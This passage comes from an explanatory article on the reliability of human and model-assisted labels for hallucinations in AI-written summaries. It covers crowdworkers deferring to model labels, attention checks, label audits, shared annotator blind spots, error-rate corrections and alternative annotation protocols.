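| Highlighted source sentences | 0.28 |
| Highlights and the model's label | 0.55 |
| Highlights, label and reason | 0.63 |

In the full dataset, alpha averaged 0.60 and ranged from 0.42 for medical papers to 0.78 for everyday conversations and how-to articles. For meeting summaries it was 0.65, compared with 0.40 among professional linguists in an earlier collection.

Lee and colleagues argue that workers didn't accept the model's labels indiscriminately. Counted by individual judgement, workers overturned 19.3% of its error flags (398 of 2,061) and 2.6% of its "no error" labels (578 of 22,338). The model had missed about a quarter of the errors that workers marked, so at least some workers did more than confirm its flags. But overall, workers accepted the model's label in 96% of judgements.

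If each worker had overturned the model's labels at these rates, but at random and independently of the other two, alpha would have been about 0.57, almost as high as the reported 0.60. If workers had mostly been catching real mistakes by the model, they would often have overturned the same labels, and alpha would have been considerably higher. The comparison is inexact because the reported figure is an average over subject areas, but it suggests that workers agreed with one another largely because they agreed with the model.

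That agreement doesn't show that the labels are wrong, since careful workers would also accept a correct label. But it can be a problem when the dataset is used to test error-detecting software. On UniSumEval, detectors that use a language model generally matched the human labels best, and the workers who gave those labels had seen a language model's answers. Some of the detectors' lead could come from the same effect that favoured detector A in the earlier example.

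### The deliberately wrong machine label

Lee and colleagues replaced 20% of the tasks with checks to catch workers who accept every machine label. Each check used an unrelated sentence that was certain to be an error. They set the machine label to "factually correct" in some checks, where the worker had to disagree, and to "factually incorrect" in others, where the worker had to agree. They rejected submissions that failed the checks and banned workers who failed repeatedly.

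As with the two QAGS controls, a worker who always gives the same answer fails one kind of check. The checks therefore catch the crudest deference, but they don't show whether a worker defers when the model makes a subtle mistake. A worker who looked only for a change of subject and otherwise accepted every label could pass all the checks.

The unrelated sentence is an error in both kinds of check, so a worker who marks everything as an error also passes. The checks never include a correct sentence presented as flagged by the model, although the workers judged nearly a fifth of the model's real flags to be wrong.

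A better pair of checks for the Aldmere story would use plausible mistakes. The requester could wrongly label "A new pool is due to open on Mill Street in 2028" as correct, giving the reason that the article announces a new pool for 2028. The second check could wrongly label "Three councillors voted against closing the pool" as an error, giving the reason that the article mentions no such councillors. A worker would have to read the article to reject either label. These checks would still not stop a worker who uses a better chatbot than the requester's.

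### Agreement, accuracy and deference

UniSumEval reports agreement but doesn't compare the labels with experts' labels, so it can't show whether machine help made them more accurate. Other experiments give reason to doubt that it did. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels and, as a result, with one another.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured the accuracy of Prolific workers' labels directly, by comparing them with high-quality human labels. The workers used web searches to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers also built a model that searched the web, quoted evidence, gave its reasoning and labelled the sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the share of runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence.

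Ten separate groups, averaging 72 workers each, saw different parts of the model's output or none of it. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was at most 62%, and the model was right on 60.5% of them.

When the language model was right, workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and labels were 84% to 86% accurate, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When it was wrong, workers with help did significantly worse than those without, and overall they were not significantly more accurate. Warnings that the model could be mistaken did not prevent this.

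Showing just the search results and quoted evidence worked better, and was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right. The change from 61.5% to 64.0% where the model was wrong was not significant. The closest equivalent in UniSumEval is the version with highlighted source sentences, which had the lowest agreement of the three. A requester who chose the version with the highest agreement could therefore get less accurate labels.

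The 280 sentences were selected because the model was unsure of them. Across all 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers, so the average worker would have been more accurate by always accepting the model's label. UniSumEval's workers may also have become more accurate by following the model, if it was better than they were, but their labels would then add little to the model's own.

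Deference also does more harm as workers improve. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, workers had more practice and reached 82.7% accuracy without help. On the 280 hard sentences, evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing workers the full output with labels and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. The same may happen in an exclusive pool, whose members get plenty of practice.

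Requesters who still want to show machine labels can have workers record their own first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before seeing the machine's advice reduced over-reliance on it. Keeping both answers also lets the requester measure how often workers defer to the model. If a worker changes 40 labels after seeing the model's, an expert can check whether those 40 changes were improvements.

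### Models as labellers

Models can also do the labelling alone. Deng and colleagues gave two models the same task as their crowdworkers, who matched expert labels on only 67.8% of sentences in summaries of novels. GPT-4o matched the experts on 91.6% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 64.3%. GPT-4o did worse under an earlier method that gave it the whole book instead of the relevant passage. It matched the experts on only 52.9%, and each evaluation run cost $10.50 instead of $0.53.

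GPT-4o judged summaries from six models, including its own, and came out as the most faithful. That result may be correct, but 8.4% of its labels were wrong by the experts' standard, and those errors could have affected the ranking if it judged its own summaries more leniently.

Schmidtová and colleagues' results on hotel highlights were much less encouraging. GPT-4o marked 556 passages as errors, while the two sets of human labels for the same texts had 320 and 315. GPT-4o's reasons were often nonsensical. Another model, o3-mini, marked very few passages but was usually right about those. Telling the models to be lenient and showing them a correct highlight made them mark even more errors. The human labels in this campaign were also poor, so low agreement with them is weak evidence about a model's accuracy. The large difference between the two models is more informative, because it means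 the measured error rate could depend heavily on which model a requester chooses.

Jain and colleagues' figures show what people can still add when a model labels better than they do. In the last two rows of the table, the model labelled most of the sentences and people labelled the 280 it was least confident about.

| Who labelled the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual workers | 75.1% |
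| Majority of workers | 80.6% |
| Model alone | 87.7% |
| Model and majority of workers | 89.3% |
| Model and majority of workers shown evidence | 91.3% |

Human labels helped because people's accuracy fell less than the model's on the difficult sentences. The requester also needed human labels for only 15% of the sentences. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose a confidence threshold that gave nearly the best result on these same sentences. When the model is confident in a wrong label, the sentence doesn't reach the human workers, so they can't correct it.

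All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. Current models probably label more accurately, so a requester has less reason to pay a crowd for every label. Human labels are still useful for sentences on which repeated runs of a model disagree, for checking a random sample of the model's confident answers, and when the only good labelling model is related to the one that wrote the summaries. Each of these uses needs far fewer labels than a full campaign, which leaves more money per label for careful workers. But the workers have to judge the sentences themselves, because a worker who asks a chatbot only adds another machine label.

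## How accurate the resulting labels are

Few labelling campaigns compare their workers' labels with an expert's. Pagnoni and colleagues did so for FRANK on 201 sentences, and the majority label of three workers agreed with one expert's label at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. They contrast this with earlier work by Falke and colleagues (2019), in which three workers reached 0.65 and more than nine workers reached at most 0.74.

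FRANK's agreement figures imply that workers reported an error in about 31% of their labels. If the expert marked a similar share, the kappa of 0.86 between the majority and the expert means they gave the same label to about 94% of the sentences, or all but a dozen. This is close to what majority voting should achieve. FRANK's workers agreed with one another about as often as people who are each right 90% of the time would, and the majority of three such workers is right 97% of the time if their mistakes are independent.

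With only 201 sentences, sampling error alone means the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.78 to 0.94. The uncertainty is larger still because the sentences came from few articles. The researchers describe the sample as ten summaries from each of two news collections, but 20 summaries would contain only about 40 sentences. They probably used every system's summary of 20 articles, which would come to about 190 sentences. They also used only one expert, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed.

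The test is also old, as FRANK's newest summarisers date from 2019 and 2020. Of the summaries, 60% contained at least one error. Some errors were obvious, and 12% of the errors were grammatical mistakes that made a sentence's meaning unclear. Current models make fewer and subtler errors, so the same controls would probably produce lower agreement with an expert.

Pagnoni and colleagues credit their interface and detailed error types for the improvement over Falke's result. That is plausible, but the two studies used different summaries and experts, and kappa also depends on how common errors are. The small gain from adding workers in Falke's study is more informative, because independent mistakes would mostly cancel out among nine workers. Many of the workers' disagreements with the experts were therefore probably mistakes they shared.

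Other comparisons have been much less favourable. The pool that Zhang and colleagues carefully selected had a reported correlation of almost zero with experts on a related task. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), a collection of story summaries, annotators agreed with experts at a kappa of only 0.2 to 0.4. The experts, three of the researchers, found 19 unfaithful summaries that the annotators missed, but they also missed 11 that the annotators caught, so the experts' errors explain part of the low agreement.

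### What audits find

Rechecking every label in a dataset is expensive, so auditors often use language models to pick out suspicious ones. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 items from each of four datasets and had several models label them. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers relabelled the item without seeing either answer. In the summarisation dataset, the models disagreed with 39.4% of the labels. The researchers sided with the models in fewer than half of those cases, and so judged 16.9% of the sampled labels wrong. In the other datasets, the share of wrong labels ranged from 6.2% to 21.2%.

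In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 items from 14 datasets. They inspected 344 items on which at least one model had contradicted the human label and three other model-based checks had approved its reasoning. They judged 117 labels wrong, or 6.7% of the 1,749, and another 159 items ambiguous. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of nine error-detecting models, and one dropped from second to fifth.

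Seo's team read a model's reasoning before deciding, which may have biased them towards the model's answer, as machine explanations did with crowdworkers. Nahum's team avoided this problem. But neither team could find wrong labels in cases the models also got wrong, so both probably undercounted the mistakes.

The audits give conflicting evidence on whether labellers mark too many errors or too few. Seo's sample included 94 items from CNN and Daily Mail summaries, half of them labelled as unsupported. After the review, the unsupported items fell from 47 to 21 and the supported ones rose from 47 to 62, so many of the marked errors were not clear errors. However, an ordinary batch contains fewer marked sentences than this sample, so it offers fewer chances to find over-marking.

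Two other audits found many missed errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with their sources. A language model listed possible errors, with instructions to suggest too many rather than too few, and people who reviewed the list confirmed errors in 128 of the summaries. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels of RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied documents, with a refined set. The refined labels mark hallucinations in 676 texts where the original labels marked none. In one, the source reported that 100 people had fallen ill, 95 passengers and five crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew".

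Part of this disagreement comes from how the auditors searched for mistakes. Reviewing unmarked summaries with a model that flags too many sentences can only reveal missed errors, while checking a sample with many marked sentences is more likely to reveal sentences wrongly marked as hallucinated. A requester can find out which mistake is more common in her own labels by drawing a random sample of both marked and unmarked sentences and having someone relabel them without seeing the old labels or a model's answers.

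### The pronoun blind spot

Screening out careless workers does not remove mistakes that careful workers share. FRANK's workers, for example, overlooked orphaned pronouns despite a test and explicit instructions. The 69.7% figure given earlier covers only sentences where two of the three workers had spotted the problem, so it is not the share of all such pronouns that workers missed. When only one worker noticed the pronoun, the majority label was "no error", so the pronoun error does not appear in the data.

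Majority voting raises the miss rate for errors that most workers overlook. If each worker independently notices 40% of orphaned pronouns, a majority of three notices only 35%. The researchers had also seen workers miss these pronouns in the practice tutorials, so carelessness during the paid work is unlikely to be the main cause.

This can distort comparisons between systems. Pronoun and other reference errors made up 33% of the errors workers recorded for BART, one of FRANK's best summarisers, but 15% for an older and much less accurate system. If workers missed many more of these errors, BART's advantage was smaller than it appeared.

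It is unclear how much this matters for newer models. Malon and Zhu's workers gave a pronoun as the reason in less than 1% of their labels. Llama 2 may rarely make this mistake, or the workers may have missed it too. Seo's audit doesn't show which is true, because the researchers used a model to remove statements with unclear references beforehand.

Workers might catch more of these errors if they checked the summary's pronouns before reading the article, if reading it leads them to supply the missing name. This would take a little extra time per summary and be easy to test in a pilot.

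### When hallucinated sentences are rare

Alongside the 94.3% agreement with the majority label mentioned earlier, Malon and Zhu report 6.8% false positives and 5.3% false negatives. They don't say whether "positive" means "error" or "no error", but the totals help to settle it. About 29% of the labels reported an error. The two readings give different rates of disagreement with the majority:

- If "positive" means "error", workers disagreed on 0.71 × 6.8% + 0.29 × 5.3% = 6.4% of sentences.
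- If it means "no error", they disagreed on 0.29 × 6.8% + 0.71 × 5.3% = 5.7%, which matches the reported 94.3%.

Judged against the majority label, workers missed 6.8% of the hallucinated sentences and wrongly marked 5.3% of the correct ones as hallucinated. These figures assume the standard definition, in which each rate is a share of the sentences with a given majority label. If Malon and Zhu instead calculated shares of the workers' own labels, "positive" could mean "error". In that case, workers would have missed about 12% of hallucinated sentences and wrongly marked about 3% of correct ones.

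Wrongly marking 5.3% of correct sentences does much more harm when hallucinations are rare than when they are common. Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its sentences. Among 1,000 sentences, a worker with these rates would correctly mark about 47 of the 50 hallucinated ones and wrongly mark about 50 of the 950 correct ones. The worker would report a hallucination rate of 9.7%, almost twice the true rate, and only about half of the marks would be right. Under the alternative definition, 62% would be right.

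A majority vote of three workers is much more accurate if their mistakes are independent. The last column of the table shows the results if all workers wrongly mark the same 3% of correct sentences, and each worker still wrongly marks 5.3% of correct sentences in total.

| True error rate | Marks that are right, one worker | Three workers, independent mistakes | Three workers, some shared mistakes |
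|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 55% | 24% |
| 5% | 48% | 86% | 62% |
| 10% | 66% | 93% | 78% |
| 27% | 87% | 98% | 92% |

At a true error rate of 5%, these shared mistakes undo nearly two thirds of the gain from using three workers. If all the wrong marks were shared, there would be almost no gain.

Malon and Zhu's figures don't measure how often workers made the same mistake, because three workers who all make it also all match the majority. The figures also slightly overstate workers' accuracy, since each worker's own label counts towards the majority. When the other two workers disagree, her label decides the majority, so she always matches it. If each worker mislabels a share e of sentences and their mistakes are independent, each disagrees with the majority on a share e × (1 − e). The reported 5.7% disagreement rate would then mean that workers mislabeled about 6.1% of sentences.

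A requester who knows how often workers err can correct the observed error rate:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Here m is the share of hallucinated sentences that workers miss, and f is the share of correct sentences that they wrongly mark. With Malon and Zhu's figures, an observed rate of 9.7% becomes (0.097 − 0.053) / 0.879, or 5%. The formula applies to averages of individual labels, which Malon and Zhu used to score their systems. For majority labels, the requester needs the values of m and f for the majority vote.

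On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the correction also widens the gap between systems from 5.7 to about 6.5 percentage points. Workers marked 31.0% of sentences from beam search, a standard method, and 25.3% from Malon and Zhu's method. The corrected rates are 29.2% and 22.8%. The ranking stays the same as long as workers make mistakes at the same rates for both systems.

When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on f, the share of correct sentences that workers wrongly mark. The observed 9.7% implies a true rate of 3.9% if f is 6.3% instead of 5.3%, and 6.1% if f is 4.3%. Measuring f to within one percentage point would take expert labels for about 1,900 correct sentences, assuming one worker's label for each, which is more than nine times as many sentences as in FRANK's comparison with an expert. For a model that rarely hallucinates, it may be cheaper to have an expert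 review every sentence that at least one worker marked. This would remove most wrong marks but would not find the errors that all the workers missed.

### Smaller units, ranking and rewriting

Changing the task may help more than stricter screening. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had freelancers judge summaries of roughly 200 words, either by rating the whole summary or by answering yes or no for each clause. Three people judged each summary. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation of their scores averaged 14.0 for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause judgements. For summaries of science fiction stories, the averages were 18.5 and 6.8.

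Averaging many answers reduces the spread by itself, so a smaller spread doesn't prove that the labels are more accurate. If annotators labeled each of 25 clauses by coin toss, their scores would have a standard deviation of only 10 points. Both methods also ranked the systems in the same order. The clearest benefit of clause labels is that they show where the error is.

The same researchers measured accuracy more directly by planting wrong names and negations in 50 clauses and leaving 50 others unchanged. Annotators labelled 93% of the clauses correctly. Highlighting relevant source passages did not help, even when the researchers had chosen the passages by hand. An accuracy of 93% is good for sources of about 5,000 words, although planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones. It would still be too low when hallucinations are rare. If 5% of clauses were hallucinated and an annotator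 mislabelled 7% of both correct and hallucinated clauses, only 41% of the clauses marked as hallucinated would actually be hallucinated.

Judging long summaries clause by clause is expensive. Having annotators judge a random half of the clauses kept the summaries' ranking much the same, but raised the standard deviation by 30% to 40%. The researchers say their findings matter less for short news summaries, which may have only two or three clauses. FRANK's workers already judged one sentence at a time, so splitting sentences further would probably help less.

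Workers who rank summaries don't have to decide how bad an error must be to count. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compared ranking with rating on Mechanical Turk. Workers either rated four summaries of an article from 1 to 5 or picked the most and least accurate of the four. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, agreement between workers (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.16 for picking and 0.04 for rating. When the researchers split the workers into two groups, the correlation between the groups' scores for the four systems was 0.88 for picking and 0.46 for rating. For XSum, where the systems differed more in quality, the two methods were about equally reliable.

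In a repeat test, which hardly any researchers run, 43 workers rated the same summaries again a week later. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points on the five-point scale, so much of the disagreement between workers may come from individual workers rating inconsistently.

Ranking can show which system is more accurate, but not how often it hallucinates, because a worker has to choose a best summary even if all four contain errors. Ranking is good for comparing similar systems, but someone who needs an error rate still has to collect labels.

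A third option is to have people correct the text and treat whatever they delete as hallucinated, much as USB's workers did. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 40 people correct 150 machine-written answers in Chinese, then compared the deletions with existing labels from other people who had highlighted the errors. Raw agreement was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for highlighting. At least half the rewriters deleted an average of 269 tokens (characters or short pieces of text) per answer, while at least half the highlighters marked 195.

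The comparison favours rewriting. Rewriters could use Google or GPT-4o, while highlighters had only Wikipedia. Rewriters may also delete accurate words to make a sentence read well, so more deletions don't necessarily mean more errors found. The researchers did not compare either method with expert labels. If workers rewrote summaries, they would at least have to decide what the source supports, but rewriting takes longer than clicking a label, and they could easily have a chatbot do it.

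### Trained annotators and experts

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) had 18 fluent English speakers label sentences as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Even after two rounds of training, they were only about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. If their mistakes had been independent, two who agreed would have been right about 92% of the time even with only two possible labels, and more often with four, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. The researchers blame the long source texts, which also seemed to cause trouble in the hotel-highlights campaign.

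Experts disagree too. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled 750 summaries by ten language models. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.749 for summaries that were either clearly consistent or clearly hallucinated. It fell to 0.679 when the researchers added a category for harmless additions, such as true background facts, and to 0.582 when they instead added one for questionable cases.

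Even these figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences, though they did not have to reach agreement. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was as low as 0 for some of the data. Discussion can correct oversights, but it also makes labels less independent, as machine suggestions did for UniSumEval's workers. FaithBench's summaries were unusually hard to label because the researchers had chosen texts on which automatic detectors disagreed. Seo's team had a similar problem with the items in their audit, on which two reviewers initially agreed only 52.4% of the time.

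*LongNovel* (2026) reports much higher agreement, 0.902, between two language researchers who checked 204 summaries of long passages from novels. But the researchers saw the summaries in pairs, one hallucinated and one clean, so they could look for the differences and check only those against the novel. An ordinary labeller has no clean version to compare, so the figure is weak evidence of how well experts would judge a single summary.

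Experts are a better standard than a crowd, but they also make mistakes. If an expert is 95% accurate and a worker's mistakes are independent of hers, a worker who is 90% accurate will agree with her on only 86% of sentences. A requester who treats one expert's labels as correct would therefore underestimate the workers' accuracy. Having two experts label a few hundred sentences separately before discussing them would show how much of the disagreement with workers comes from the experts.

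### Reporting and replication

Readers of a published error rate often can't tell which quality controls the researchers used. Schmidtová and colleagues looked for ten details in each of the 64 evaluations they surveyed, including the instructions, the annotators' pay and any quality assurance. Only eight evaluations gave all ten, 14 gave fewer than half, and 37 didn't report pay. Seven reported a pilot, three reported training and three reported screening their annotators. Some researchers probably used controls without describing them, so these counts don't measure how carefully they worked.

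Even where authors were supposed to complete a checklist on responsible research, 31 of 47 papers did not report pay and 14 did not provide their instructions. Schmidtová and colleagues also ask reviewers not to reject papers merely for low agreement, since it can reflect a subjective task instead of poor labels. Such rejections would encourage researchers to leave out low agreement scores, making labelling look easier than it is.

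Repeating a study can reveal problems that its agreement figures don't show. Reiter's *A bad way to measure hallucination* reports that two teams repeated a 2021 experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers checked sentences about basketball games against the game statistics and counted the incorrect facts. The table gives the average number of errors they counted in four-sentence extracts from human-written stories.

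| Who counted | Errors per extract |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers in the original study | 0.07 |
| Crowdworkers in the first replication | 0.66 |
| Crowdworkers in the second replication | 1.525 |
| Colleagues and students in the second replication | 0.0625 |

The highest count is 24 times the lowest. Reiter estimates the true number at about 0.5, based on a more rigorous study he helped design. If he is right, the colleagues and students missed most of the errors, so replacing the crowd with academics did not solve the problem. The academics judged only a sample of the extracts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

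Reiter suspects that workers were careless or didn't know what counted as an error. One sentence said that the Warriors had pulled away by outscoring the Nuggets 42–25 in the final 12 minutes, but the score in that period was 25–25 and the Warriors lost. Reiter counts three errors, but a worker who looked only for wrong numbers might count one. He recommends having annotators mark each error and then counting the marks. Unlike a count alone, the marks would also let a second person check which errors the first had found.
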